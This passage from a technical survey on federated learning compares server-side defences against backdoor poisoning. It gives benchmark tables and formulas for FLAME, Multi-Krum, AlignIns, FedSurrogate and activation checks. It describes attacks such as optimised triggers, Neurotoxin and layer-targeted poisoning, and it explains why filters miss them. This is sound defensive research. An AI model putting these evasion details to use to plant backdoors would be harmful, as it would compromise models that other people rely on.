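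The clustering targets models that point in unusual directions, and the clipping targets long updates. Some backdoored models are ordinary in both respects, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that no filter is certain to catch them. The added noise is meant to remove any backdoors that remain. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it does so for linear models and rely on experiments for deep networks.

The robust learning rate holds a vote on each parameter. Write $\Delta_i[k]$ for client $i$'s change to parameter $k$. The server compares the sum of the signs with a threshold $\theta$ to set that parameter's learning rate $\eta_k$, where $\eta$ is the usual server learning rate:

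$$\eta_k = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_i \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_i[k])\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten clients and $\theta = 4$, if eight clients vote to increase a parameter and two vote to decrease it, the votes sum to 6 and the server applies the average change as usual. If the vote is six to four, the sum is 2 and the server moves the parameter opposite to the average change. Ozdayi and colleagues reason that a backdoor depends on some parameters that only the attackers want to move in a given direction. But honest clients with different data can also split the vote, and the server then reverses useful learning.

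### The BackFed experiments

Dao and colleagues tested all of these rules in BackFed under the same conditions. For CIFAR-10, they used the federation described earlier (100 clients, ten per round), with Dirichlet α = 0.5 and 10% of clients malicious. They first trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, for 2,000 rounds without an attacker, until it reached 74% main accuracy. The server then ran each defence for 300 attack-free rounds so that training could adjust to it. The attack took place over the next 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without poisoning to measure how long the backdoor lasted.

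Whenever the server sampled a malicious client during the attack window, that client poisoned 20 of the 64 images in every training batch. The fixed trigger was a 5 × 5 pixel patch. Two other attacks, A3FL and IBA, optimise the trigger so that the current model responds to it strongly. In a separate test, the attackers took part in only one round and scaled up their updates so that averaging would not dilute them. The table gives ASR on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack window. A dash means there is no published figure.

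| Server rule | Fixed trigger, repeated attack | Fixed trigger, one scaled attack | A3FL, repeated attack | IBA, repeated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 31.9% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | – | 60.5% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | – | 99.6% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 0.0% | 64.5% | 60.8% |

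Against the repeated fixed-trigger attack, FLAME detected 11.5% of the malicious updates, while Multi-Krum detected 83%. An average round contains one malicious update, so the attackers send about 300 over the window. At these rates, FLAME misses about 265 of them and Multi-Krum about 50.

Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know, and it removed exactly that many. For every malicious update it missed, it therefore removed an honest one, which is why its precision was also 83%. It removed nothing in rounds without an attacker, so its false positive rate in those rounds was zero.

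FLAME had low recall, and ASR was higher with it than with plain averaging. Its precision was 4.1%, whereas flagging updates at random would give about 15%, because rounds with at least one attacker contain about 1.5 malicious updates on average. The published precision and recall imply that FLAME flagged almost half of the honest updates in those rounds but only about one malicious update in nine. Removing so many honest updates would raise the attackers' share of the average from about 15% to 23%, which probably explains part of the increase in ASR.

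The robust learning rate has a good average in the table, but its results varied widely. ASR reached 100% in at least one round of the fixed-trigger test, and it stayed above 50% for 97 rounds after the attack ended. The rule also lowered main accuracy. When Dao and colleagues trained from scratch without an attacker, main accuracy was 27.9% with the robust learning rate and 74.8% with plain averaging. Norm clipping reached 73.3%, FLAME 72.6%, Multi-Krum 72.5% and Krum 68.2%. However, Ozdayi and colleagues found only a small loss of accuracy in their own tests.

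### A correction to the FLAME result

A November 2026 test by Lian, Zeng and Wang, reported in *SoK*, used a very similar set-up and supports the Multi-Krum result but not the FLAME result. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round and α = 0.5. They had four attackers instead of ten, a 200-round window and five poisoned images per batch of 64. The figures below are averages over five runs in which all attackers used the same complete trigger.

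| Server rule | Malicious updates admitted | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 87.0% |
| Clipping with noise | 100%, after clipping | 71.5% |
| FLAME | 21.8% | 27.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 5.2% | 9.4% |

FLAME caught 78% of the malicious updates in the newer test, against 11.5% in BackFed. Several differences between the tests could contribute to this gap. In the newer test, malicious clients trained for six passes over their data in each round and honest clients for two, which may have made the malicious updates easier to recognise. BackFed also had more attackers and a higher share of poisoned images.

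Software could also affect the results. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which keeps running averages of the activations alongside the trained parameters. A careless implementation passes these averages through the defence as if they were ordinary updates. Lian and colleagues made this mistake at first, and all 20 of their FLAME runs on CIFAR-10 broke down within eight rounds. The figures in the table come from the corrected code. No published evidence shows that BackFed has the same fault, but Dao and colleagues themselves warn that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to its settings and that poor tuning could make it reject honest updates. The 84.2% is therefore better read as evidence that FLAME can fail badly than as its typical performance.

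The newer test also shows that Multi-Krum can succeed without being given the number of attackers in each round. Lian and colleagues had it discard two updates every round, regardless of how many were malicious. With four attackers among 100 clients, more than two should appear together in only about 0.3% of rounds, so discarding two was nearly always enough. An average round had 0.4 malicious updates, so on average at least 1.6 of the two discarded updates were honest. Main accuracy under attack was still 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for FLAME and 86.6% for clipping with noise.

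A second benchmark supports the same ranking on a different kind of data. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) mainly studies networks without a central server, but it also includes a centralised comparison on smartphone motion-sensor data, with 15% of clients malicious. The attack, Neurotoxin, is designed to plant a backdoor that survives later honest training. Multi-Krum and FLAME kept ASR at about 16% to 21%, while norm clipping and some other defences left the backdoor in place.

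### Many weak updates or one strong one

Norm clipping works much better against a single scaled attack than against repeated attacks. In BackFed, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the single scaled attack from 99.4% to 0.0%, because clipping removes the extra length that scaling gives an update. Against repeated attacks, whose updates need no scaling, ASR fell only from 58.2% to 48.9%. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, had an even larger gap, with an ASR of 0.8% for the scaled attack and 82.6% for the repeated one.

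A tighter limit does not solve the problem. When Lian and colleagues set the limit at the median length of honest updates, measured over 300 attack-free rounds, ASR was still 71.5%. More noise would weaken the backdoor further but also harm the model. In their calibration run, main accuracy fell by 0.8 points at the chosen noise level, 2.1 points at twice that level and 16.1 points at ten times that level.

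Repeated attacks work because small contributions add up over many rounds. In the same study, a single attacker among 100 clients reached an ASR of 51.5% by the end of the 200-round window with no defence in place. The server samples such a client about 20 times in that window. Four attackers, who send about 80 updates in total, reached 87.0%. A filter that misses a modest share of updates can therefore let a backdoor through if the attack goes on long enough. The backdoor fades once poisoning stops. After 100 further rounds with only honest clients, ASR fell to 17.2% for the single attacker and 53.2% for the four.

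Krum has the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 5.1% against the repeated attack and 75.8% against the scaled one. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, which gave them good scores. This can happen only when several scaled updates arrive in the same round, since a lone distant update would get the worst score. Raising $f$ to prepare for more attackers also makes it easier for a small, tight group to score well, because each score then covers fewer neighbours. With ten clients, it covers seven if $f = 1$ but only five if $f = 3$. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, however, Krum kept ASR at 0.6% against the scaled attack.

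A server does not know in advance which kind of attack it will face, so it cannot choose its rule to suit the attack. Norm clipping before Krum would shorten the scaled updates, but they could still form a tight group that points in the wrong direction.

### Uneven client data

Results on FEMNIST also show how much Multi-Krum depends on honest clients being similar. Each client holds images from one writer, so the clients differ naturally rather than through a Dirichlet split. Dao and colleagues used 3,550 clients, with 30 per round. Multi-Krum's recall for the fixed trigger fell from 83% on CIFAR-10 to 26.3%, although it was still given the number of attackers. Recall was 13.9% for A3FL and 0.2% for IBA. Discarding updates at random would have caught about 10% of the malicious ones, so in the IBA test the malicious updates were closer to the centre than most honest ones.

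FLAME's recall rose to 69.4% for the fixed trigger, but its precision was only 13.5%, not far above the 10% share of malicious clients. It found more attackers mainly by rejecting about half of all clients. Later sections cover DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator, the two BackFed detectors that use more than raw parameters.

The CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST tests differ in their images, network, number of clients and number sampled per round, as well as in how evenly the data is divided. The decentralised experiments of Bouchiha and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because they changed only how the data was divided. Each of 20 clients receives models from ten neighbours and filters them itself. The figures are the highest ASR at any honest client under the A3FL attack, with 15% of clients malicious. GTSRB is a set of photographs of German traffic signs.

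| Dataset | Rule | IID data | Non-IID data, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Multi-Krum | 4.9% | 85.1% |
| GTSRB | FLAME | 4.7% | 36.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 37.0% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | FLAME | 40.0% | 43.6% |

Uneven data weakened Multi-Krum more than it did FLAME. Bouchiha and colleagues attribute this to Multi-Krum's assumption that honest updates lie close together. A client with ten neighbours receives fewer models than most servers would and starts from its own model, so the exact figures may not apply to a central server. But the direction of the effect agrees with the FEMNIST results and with the conditions of Krum's proof.

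The same α also gave very different results across studies. Lian and colleagues used α = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 with a central server, and Multi-Krum admitted only 5.2% of malicious updates. But their trigger was fixed, and attackers made up 4% of clients. Uneven data seem to matter most when the attack is also hard to detect for other reasons.

### Triggers that work without poisoning

Multi-Krum's recall on CIFAR-10 in BackFed hardly varied between attacks, but ASR varied from almost nothing to 100%, so the share of attackers it found did not determine whether it stopped the backdoor. The table below adds two attacks to those in the first table. One splits a trigger into pieces and gives each attacker a different piece, and the other uses rare natural images, like the Southwest Airlines planes in the previous section.

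| Attack | Malicious updates found by Multi-Krum | ASR with Multi-Krum | ASR with plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split trigger | 83.7% | 3.4% | 37.8% |
| Fixed trigger | 83.0% | 12.2% | 58.2% |
| Rare natural images | 83.5% | 35.4% | 46.6% |
| A3FL | 84.5% | 60.5% | 96.9% |
| IBA | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

In Dao and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum identified IBA's updates almost as well as those of the fixed-trigger attack, though the backdoor still worked every time. The detection result contradicts their statement that precision and recall fall to near-random levels for every detector when the trigger is optimised.

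Part of the explanation is that an optimised trigger needs little or no help from poisoning. IBA and A3FL use the current global model to search for patterns that push many different images into the same wrong class. This explains the ASR of up to 60%, mentioned earlier, that Dao and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 before the poisoning began. Even a filter with perfect recall could not have lowered that figure, because no poisoned updates had been submitted yet.

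The other 40 percentage points have at least two possible sources. At 81.8% recall, about 55 of the 300 malicious updates still reached the average, and they may have strengthened the model's response to the trigger. The attacker could also keep improving the trigger as the global model changed. An experiment in which the attacker optimises the trigger but sends only honest updates would separate these two effects. Without that experiment, the 100% ASR cannot be attributed entirely to failed detection.

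The decentralised experiments suggest that how well a defence works depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Bouchiha and colleagues found that IBA exceeded 67% ASR against all thirteen defences they tested, even with IID data. On IID traffic signs, IBA reached only 4.6% against Multi-Krum and 10.0% against FLAME. They suggest that CIFAR-10 classifiers separate their classes by smaller margins, which IBA can exploit under any aggregation rule. When the clean model is harder to fool, the attacker relies more on poisoned updates, so filtering them has more effect.

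A feature check would face the same limit as a parameter check. If the clean global model already responds to the trigger, honest clients' models will usually respond to it too, so this weakness does not distinguish them from the attacker's model. A defence would have to make the global model itself more resistant, for example by training it on images with adversarial patterns and correct labels. The robust learning rate was the only rule in BackFed that held IBA below 100% on CIFAR-10, at 60.8%, but its main accuracy was poor, which makes this success doubtful. Dao and colleagues speculate that reversing some updates broke part of the link between the pattern and the target class.

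Bugs in attack code can also exaggerate how well optimised triggers work. Dao and colleagues found that the original A3FL program allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. A fair test of a filter would report the ASR of the same trigger on an unpoisoned model, so readers can see how much of the final ASR any filter could have prevented.

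## Parameter filters that examine signs and single layers

The parameters may still contain evidence of a backdoor that a norm or a whole-model cosine misses. A server can compute finer measures from the same update, such as the signs of its largest entries or the direction of a single layer. If these measures detect the backdoor, the server may not need activations or a probe set.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *FLTracer*. They observed that the first layers of a network usually receive larger updates than the deep ones, so they dominate any measure of the whole update. When an attacker alters only part of a model, the normal values elsewhere hide the change. FLTracer therefore separately examines four features, all taken from parameters rather than activations: an update's signs, the rank of each entry among the clients, the classification layer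 and the kernels of each convolutional layer.

Backdoored models deviated most in the deeper layers, but so did some honest models trained on very uneven data. To separate the two, FLTracer compares each client's update with its earlier ones, assuming that honest clients' data change slowly and attacks begin abruptly. Zhang and colleagues report average recall above 96.88% and a false positive rate below 2.67% on non-IID data. The comparison with past rounds works best if an attacker behaves honestly for a while first.

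### How one layer disappears in a whole-model cosine

The cosine between two updates $a$ and $b$ is a weighted sum of the cosines within their layers:

$$\cos(a,b) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{\|a_\ell\|\,\|b_\ell\|}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}\,\cos(a_\ell, b_\ell)$$

If both updates have the same length in each layer, a layer's weight is its share of the squared length. Suppose one layer has a share of 1%, and two honest clients have a cosine of 0.20 in every layer. An attacker turns that one layer so that its cosine with the honest clients falls to −0.30, without changing its length. The whole-model cosine becomes

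$$0.99 \times 0.20 + 0.01 \times (-0.30) = 0.195$$

Suppose, again for illustration, that honest clients' cosine similarities have a standard deviation of 0.05 over the whole model and 0.10 within the layer, where fewer entries make the measure noisier.

| Measure | Honest client | Attacker | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine over the whole model | 0.20 | 0.195 | 0.1 |
| Cosine within the altered layer | 0.20 | −0.30 | 5 |

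A cut-off at three standard deviations catches the attacker only within the layer. A norm check would not help, because no length has changed.

Each extra layer a filter tests is another chance to reject an honest client. If scores are normally distributed, a two-sided cut-off at three standard deviations wrongly flags about 0.3% of honest clients on each layer. Over 20 layers, about 5% of honest clients would fail at least one test if the layers' scores are independent. Uneven data make this worse if they affect some layers more than others.

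### AlignIns

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, combine a coarse and a fine measure of direction in a filter named AlignIns. Each round has four steps:

1. The server computes the cosine between each update and the current global model. This measures how far a client pushes the weights in the direction they already point.
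2. For each parameter, the server finds the sign that most clients' updates share. It then takes the largest 30% of entries in each update, by absolute value, and computes the share that have the majority sign.
3. It converts both measures into scores by subtracting the median across clients and dividing by the standard deviation. It discards any update with a score above 1 or below −1 on either measure.
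4. It clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them.

Suppose a model has ten parameters and a client's three largest entries in magnitude are +0.9, −0.8 and +0.5. If the majority sign is positive for all three, the client's sign agreement is two thirds. The calculation leaves out the seven smaller entries so that many near-zero values do not outweigh the important ones. The cut-offs work in both directions, so the server also rejects updates whose agreement with the majority is unusually high.

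The standard deviation in step 3 makes the filter's strictness depend on the attackers. If 4 of 20 clients are malicious and all lie a distance $D$ from a tight honest group, the standard deviation is about $0.4D$. The attackers score 2.5 and fail, while the honest clients pass easily. If the attackers' values resemble the honest ones and each measure is normally distributed, a cut-off of one standard deviation rejects about 32% of clients on one measure and about 53% on two independent measures.

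Xu and colleagues tested AlignIns with 20 clients, 4 of them malicious. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at Dirichlet α = 0.5. The ASR ranges cover three attacks (a fixed trigger, a split trigger and Neurotoxin), each tested with 30% and with 50% of the attackers' data poisoned. The perfect filter is an idealised server that removes every malicious update and no others.

| Server rule | ASR | Main accuracy without an attack |
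|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 42.2–86.3% | 85.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 1.2–95.6% | 70.9% |
| Robust learning rate | 0.2–3.3% | 59.9% |
| AlignIns | 1.1–2.7% | 83.8% |
| Perfect filter | 1.8% | 85.1% |

On CIFAR-100, AlignIns kept ASR at or below 1.2%, but main accuracy without an attack fell from 63.3% to 59.2%. With IID data, ASR was below 3% on both datasets. When the server sampled 20 of 100 clients per round, ASR was 1.9% on non-IID CIFAR-10. Against F3BA, an attack with an optimised trigger, ASR was 2.3% at α = 0.5 and 5.2% at α = 0.3, compared with more than 93% under plain averaging. In a test on classifying the sentiment of short messages, ASR was 41.4%, but it was 41.6% even with the perfect filter, so almost none of it came from missed attackers.

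An ablation on CIFAR-10 with the fixed trigger separates the steps:

| Version | ASR, IID data | ASR, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement only | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Cosine with the global model only | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Both measures, no clipping | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both measures and clipping | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Either measure alone was enough on IID data, but on non-IID data even the two together left an ASR of 47%. The final drop came from clipping, which acts on the length of the whole update. The missed attackers therefore probably sent longer updates than most clients, and the finer measures do not account for all of the defense's effect. The ablation does not include clipping alone. Without clipping, the ASR was 77.9% when the sign measure used the largest 50% of entries and 61.8% when it used 70%. This uneven pattern suggests that chance affected some of these figures.

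Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on κ, the measure from the earlier theory section of how far the server's update can be from the honest average. With $n$ clients, $m$ of them malicious, the proof requires $m < n/(3+\epsilon)$ for some positive $\epsilon$, so attackers must make up less than a third. At least $n-2m$ updates must also pass the filter. The squared distance is then at most

$$\kappa = \left(1+\frac{m}{n-2m}\right)\left[\left(\frac{2}{\epsilon}+1\right)\left(2\bar{\nu}+\bar{\zeta}\right)+8c^2\right]$$

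where $c$ is the clipping limit, $\bar{\nu}$ bounds the noise in honest gradients and $\bar{\zeta}$ bounds the differences between honest clients. This is a loose bound. Clipping already keeps the server's average no longer than $c$. If the honest average is no longer than $c$ either, the two can be at most $2c$ apart, which gives a squared distance of $4c^2$ whatever the filter lets through. The theorem never promises less than $8c^2$, so in that case it adds nothing to the effect of clipping. A second theorem limits how far the model can drift over a whole run, but with a constant server learning rate of 1 that limit more than doubles every round.

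### FedSurrogate

AlignIns never looks at layers separately. FedSurrogate, the filter that Abacha and colleagues propose, starts by choosing which layers to examine. For each layer $\ell$ it averages the cosine distance over all pairs of the $N$ clients:

$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(\Delta_i^\ell,\Delta_j^\ell)\right)$$

The server keeps the five layers with the highest values and clusters the clients using only those layers. It trusts the largest cluster, which must contain more than half the clients, and treats the remaining clients as suspects.

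The server then rechecks both groups. It scores how closely each client's weights in a fixed set of middle and deep layers align with the average update, and averages the scores over past rounds. It removes outliers from the trusted group and readmits suspects with acceptable scores at a reduced weight of 0.7. The paper describes high scores as typical of honest clients, but its rules demote high scorers and readmit low ones, so one of the two must have the sign reversed.

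For each remaining suspect, the server replaces the five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client, keeps the other layers, and averages in the result at a weight of 0.3. This is meant to retain what a wrongly flagged client has learned, but if the backdoor lies partly outside the selected layers, some of it also remains.

A layer can have high divergence without an attack. In the earlier example, with 4 attackers among 20 clients and a cosine of 0.90 between attackers, the altered layer has an average distance $d_\ell$ of 0.95, compared with about 0.80 in the other layers. But a layer in which honest clients were at right angles to each other because of their different labels would score 1.00 and rank higher. Choosing five layers instead of one makes the selection more likely to include the altered layer.

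Abacha and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at α = 0.5, with 4 of 20 clients malicious. Against a fixed trigger, a split trigger and Neurotoxin, ASR on CIFAR-10 was 1.6% to 2.1%. The filter found at least 99% of attackers and flagged 5% to 9% of honest clients. Average main accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 90.1% for plain averaging. The defence remained effective with up to 35% of clients malicious, but ASR rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%.

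A separate test used an attack that poisons only the few layers most important to the backdoor, which is the case the dilution argument is about.

| Dataset | ASR | Attackers found | Honest clients flagged | Main accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.08% | 95.5% | 16.4% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.18% | 99.8% | 1.8% | 63.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the server flagged an average of 3.8 of the 4 attackers and 2.6 of the 16 honest clients per round, for a precision of about 59%. It stopped the backdoor but wrongly flagged honest clients more often than in the other tests. The published results include no ASR for this attack under plain averaging or any other filter, so it is unclear how strong the attack was or whether a whole-model cosine would have missed it.

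FLAME caught nearly every attacker in the other three attacks on CIFAR-10 even though it compares whole models, so dilution evidently did not hide them. FedSurrogate's advantage was flagging far fewer honest clients, and the second check, which readmits suspects, could explain much of that difference.

### FedDAB and FedDLAD

The names of two other defences can mislead readers about what the server examines. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* presents FedDAB, in which honest clients train with an extra term that draws their internal features towards those of the global model, which should make honest updates more alike. The server never receives activations. It computes each update's average cosine similarity with the other updates and the sign agreement of its largest 30% of entries, using signs from the current round and the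 previous three. It then applies median-based scores and clipping, much as AlignIns does, and the paper's proof gives the same formula for κ.

In an ablation on CIFAR-100 with 30% of clients malicious and α = 0.5, the cosine check alone left an ASR of 21% to 33% across four attacks, and the sign check alone left about 12% to 13%. Using both reduced ASR to 5% to 9% when the sign check used every entry, and to 1.1% to 1.4% when it used only the largest half. The extra training term then lowered ASR by less than half a point, so most of the protection in this test came from combining the two parameter checks and ignoring small entries.

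FedDAB also kept ASR between 2% and 6% on CIFAR-10 when the data was split very unevenly across clients (α = 0.1). Its average ASR of only 5% to 6% with 60% of clients malicious is less plausible. A filter that treats the median as normal should admit mostly attackers when they are the majority, so something other than detection may have suppressed the backdoor.

In *FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025), "dual-layer" refers to two stages of detection, not to layers of a network. The first stage computes the cosine distances between whole models and looks for clients with weak connections to their neighbours. The second goes through the updates parameter by parameter and reverses the sign of any value far outside the middle half of the clients' values. The server then readmits suspects whose corrected updates point in a similar direction to the trusted average.

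The whole-model stage was enough on IID data, where it kept the attack success rate (ASR) at or below 0.5% on three image datasets. On non-IID data, the average ASR with this stage alone was 77.3%. Adding the parameter-by-parameter stage reduced ASR to 1.8% on two of the datasets and 8.2% on CIFAR-10. Of the defences covered here, this one gives the clearest evidence that finer parameter measures can stop attacks that a coarse one misses.

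But part of the repair comes from counteracting the attackers' updates. In this report's opening example, nine clients moved a parameter by +0.1 and a tenth moved it by −0.9. Setting the outlier to zero gives an average of 0.09, while reversing it gives 0.18, almost twice the honest clients' +0.1. When Ding and colleagues set outliers to zero or replaced them with the median, ASR stayed above 40% even on CIFAR-10, where these methods did best. Reversing the signs brought average ASR to 2.4% across four datasets. Zeroing the outliers should have stopped the backdoor if they had carried all of it, so some of it was probably in values that looked normal, and the reversed values probably helped to cancel it.

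### Conflicting retests and missing comparisons

Most of these results come from the teams that designed the filters, but two other teams used AlignIns as a baseline, and their findings differ sharply.

| Test of AlignIns on CIFAR-10 | Dirichlet α | Malicious clients | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 0.5 | 20% | 1.1–2.7% |
| Abacha and colleagues, fixed trigger | 0.5 | 20% | 87.8% |
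| Abacha and colleagues, split trigger | 0.5 | 20% | 1.0% |
| Abacha and colleagues, Neurotoxin | 0.5 | 20% | 93.2% |
| FedDAB paper, four attacks | 1.0 | 30% | 2.9–3.3% |

In Abacha and colleagues' tests on this dataset, AlignIns flagged honest clients more often (40% to 42%) than attackers (31% to 35%). These rates are in the range expected from its narrow cut-offs when attackers do not stand out. The split-trigger backdoor failed even though the filter missed about two thirds of the attackers. The team found AlignIns effective on IID data and on CIFAR-100, with ASR below 0.4%.

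The original test and the unfavourable one both used an α of 0.5, so α cannot explain the disagreement. The unfavourable test had a larger network, a different trigger and attackers that trained for more passes over their data than honest clients did. Any of these differences, or the software, could have affected the result. FLAME's results vary in a similar way, with an ASR of about 2% or less on CIFAR-10 in Abacha and colleagues' experiments and 78.3% in Ding and colleagues' at the same α. Fenaux and colleagues also argue, without testing it, that an attacker who knows AlignIns could evade it. A later section covers such attackers.

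None of these comparisons includes a filter that examines activations. The closest is FLShield, which has trusted participants test submitted models on held-out data. In Abacha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it caught only about 12% of attackers, and ASR ranged from 29% to nearly 100%. This is weak evidence about feature checks, because FLShield judges models by their performance on that data rather than by their hidden features. A direct test would apply a whole-model cosine, a layer-by-layer cosine and an activation check to the same submitted models and count the attackers each one misses. The cut-offs would be set so that each check rejects the same share of honest clients.

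## Filters that read only features or behaviour

A feature check starts from the activation matrices introduced earlier, which have one row per probe sample and one column per hidden unit. Each submitted model produces one matrix, and the server has to decide which matrices look wrong. Many filters compare the matrices using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or centred kernel alignment (CKA), though the server could also take the Frobenius norm of the difference between two matrices.

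### Two ways to compare activations

MMD treats each matrix as a cloud of points and measures how far apart two clouds are. It needs a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two activation vectors are. If one model produces $x_1,\dots,x_n$ on the probe samples and another produces $y_1,\dots,y_n$, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

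The first two terms are the average similarity within each cloud, and the third compares the clouds with each other. With the simplest kernel, $k(a,b)=a\cdot b$, MMD is the distance between the two models' average activations. A Gaussian kernel, whose value falls smoothly as two vectors move apart, also responds to differences in the spread and shape of the clouds.

CKA compares how two models arrange the samples relative to one another. The server subtracts each column's mean from the two matrices to get $\tilde H_1$ and $\tilde H_2$, then computes

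$$K=\tilde H_1\tilde H_1^{\top},\qquad L=\tilde H_2\tilde H_2^{\top},\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}$$

The entry $K_{ij}$ is large when samples $i$ and $j$ have similar activations in the first model. CKA is 1 when both models produce the same pattern of similarities between samples and 0 when the two patterns are unrelated.

Suppose two models with a two-unit layer process the same three samples:

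$$H_1=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\2&0\\1&3\end{bmatrix},\qquad H_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&3\\2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The second model has swapped the activations of the first and third samples. Both matrices contain the same three rows, so MMD is zero with any kernel. CKA does register the swap. Every column has a mean of 1, and the centred matrices give

$$K=\begin{bmatrix}2&0&-2\\0&2&-2\\-2&-2&4\end{bmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{bmatrix}4&-2&-2\\-2&2&0\\-2&0&2\end{bmatrix}$$

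The products of matching entries add up to 28, and each matrix has a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{40}$, so CKA is 28/40 = 0.7.

If the second model instead adds 1 to every activation of the first, the average activations move from (1, 1) to (2, 2), and MMD with the simple kernel is about 1.41. CKA is exactly 1, because the samples keep the same positions relative to one another. CKA would also be 1 if a client multiplied every activation by the same factor.

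*FedCKA* (2026), which uses CKA to decide which layers driving systems should share, points out that the order of the neurons does not affect CKA. This is useful for comparing networks that started from different random weights. In a federation, neurons rarely change order, so a server that uses CKA loses information about shifts and scale and gains little from ignoring neuron order.

### Early activation checks

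FLARE, from 2022, uses MMD to compare the penultimate-layer activations of every pair of submitted models. The server gives a higher trust score to models that are close to many others, then weights the average by these scores instead of rejecting any models. Dao and colleagues describe this as a form of peer evaluation. The next section compares FLARE's results with FLAME's.

Two filters from 2024 changed different parts of this design. FedAvgCKA replaced MMD with CKA and favours clients whose activations resemble the other clients'. CrowdGuard moved the inspection to the clients, which run each other's models on their own data, examine the hidden layers and vote on which models look poisoned. This means the probe samples come from the real training data, but malicious clients can vote too. CrowdGuard also relies on trusted hardware to keep the models private.

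*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks with Feature Activation-Based Detection and Model Recovery* (Ma, Shen and Lam, 2024) compares clients' activation matrices on shared validation data and flags clients that are often outliers. Removing a client also loses what it learned from its data, so the server restores part of that contribution. The amount depends on how far the client's past activations are from those of the current models.

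All of these methods depend on which layer the server reads. Obioma and colleagues tested this with their own filter, which also uses some parameter measures, against the Neurotoxin attack on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5. Attack success rate (ASR) was 1.4% when the filter read the penultimate layer and 10.6% when it read a middle layer. When they joined an early, a middle and the penultimate layer into one vector, ASR rose to 92.8%, about as high as with no defence. They suggest that the extra dimensions diluted the signal, much as a cosine taken over the whole model dilutes a change in one layer.

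The penultimate layer is not always the best choice either. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)* studies a filter that screens inputs to a finished model, and reports that poisoned and clean samples do not always separate clearly at the layer before the fully connected ones, which existing defences usually use. The best layer may therefore depend on the attack, and the server does not know which attack it faces.

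### Representational dissimilarity

A more recent filter avoids choosing a hidden layer by reading the model's outputs. It uses representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience that compares two systems by which inputs each one treats as alike. *Exploring Representational Similarity Analysis to Protect Federated Learning from Data Poisoning* (2024) had already applied it to clients that deliberately mislabel their data. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* applies it to backdoors, in these steps:

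1. The server runs every submitted model on 100 clean samples per class and records the output vectors.
2. For each model, it computes the cosine distance between the outputs for every pair of samples. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 samples, this gives 499,500 distances per model.
3. It compares two models by the correlation between their lists of distances, $u$ and $v$:

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{\sum_i(u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(u_i-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(v_i-\bar v)^2}}$$

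4. It computes each client's local outlier factor, the measure of isolation described earlier, using half of the clients as neighbours. A score near 1 is normal, and the server removes clients that score above 1.5.
5. If the clients that remain are still unusually far apart, the server lowers the cut-off and repeats the test until it finds no more outliers.

For example, suppose the inputs are two photographs of cats and one of a dog. In one model, the distance between outputs is 0.1 for the two cats, 0.9 for the first cat and the dog, and 0.8 for the second cat and the dog. A second model gives 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9. All three distances are 0.1 larger, so the correlation is perfect and $d$ is 0. A third model gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, because its output for the second cat is now close to its output for the dog. Between this model and the first, $d$ is 0.32.

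The main experiments used ten clients on three image datasets and two text datasets, with both IID and mildly skewed data (α = 0.9). In the detection tests, 0% to 40% of the clients were malicious and poisoned a single round. The paper reports an average F1 score of 0.982 on IID data and 0.970 on non-IID data. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 when a filter makes no mistakes. Across the non-IID tests, the filter wrongly flagged 1.6% of honest clients and missed 0.6% of attackers.

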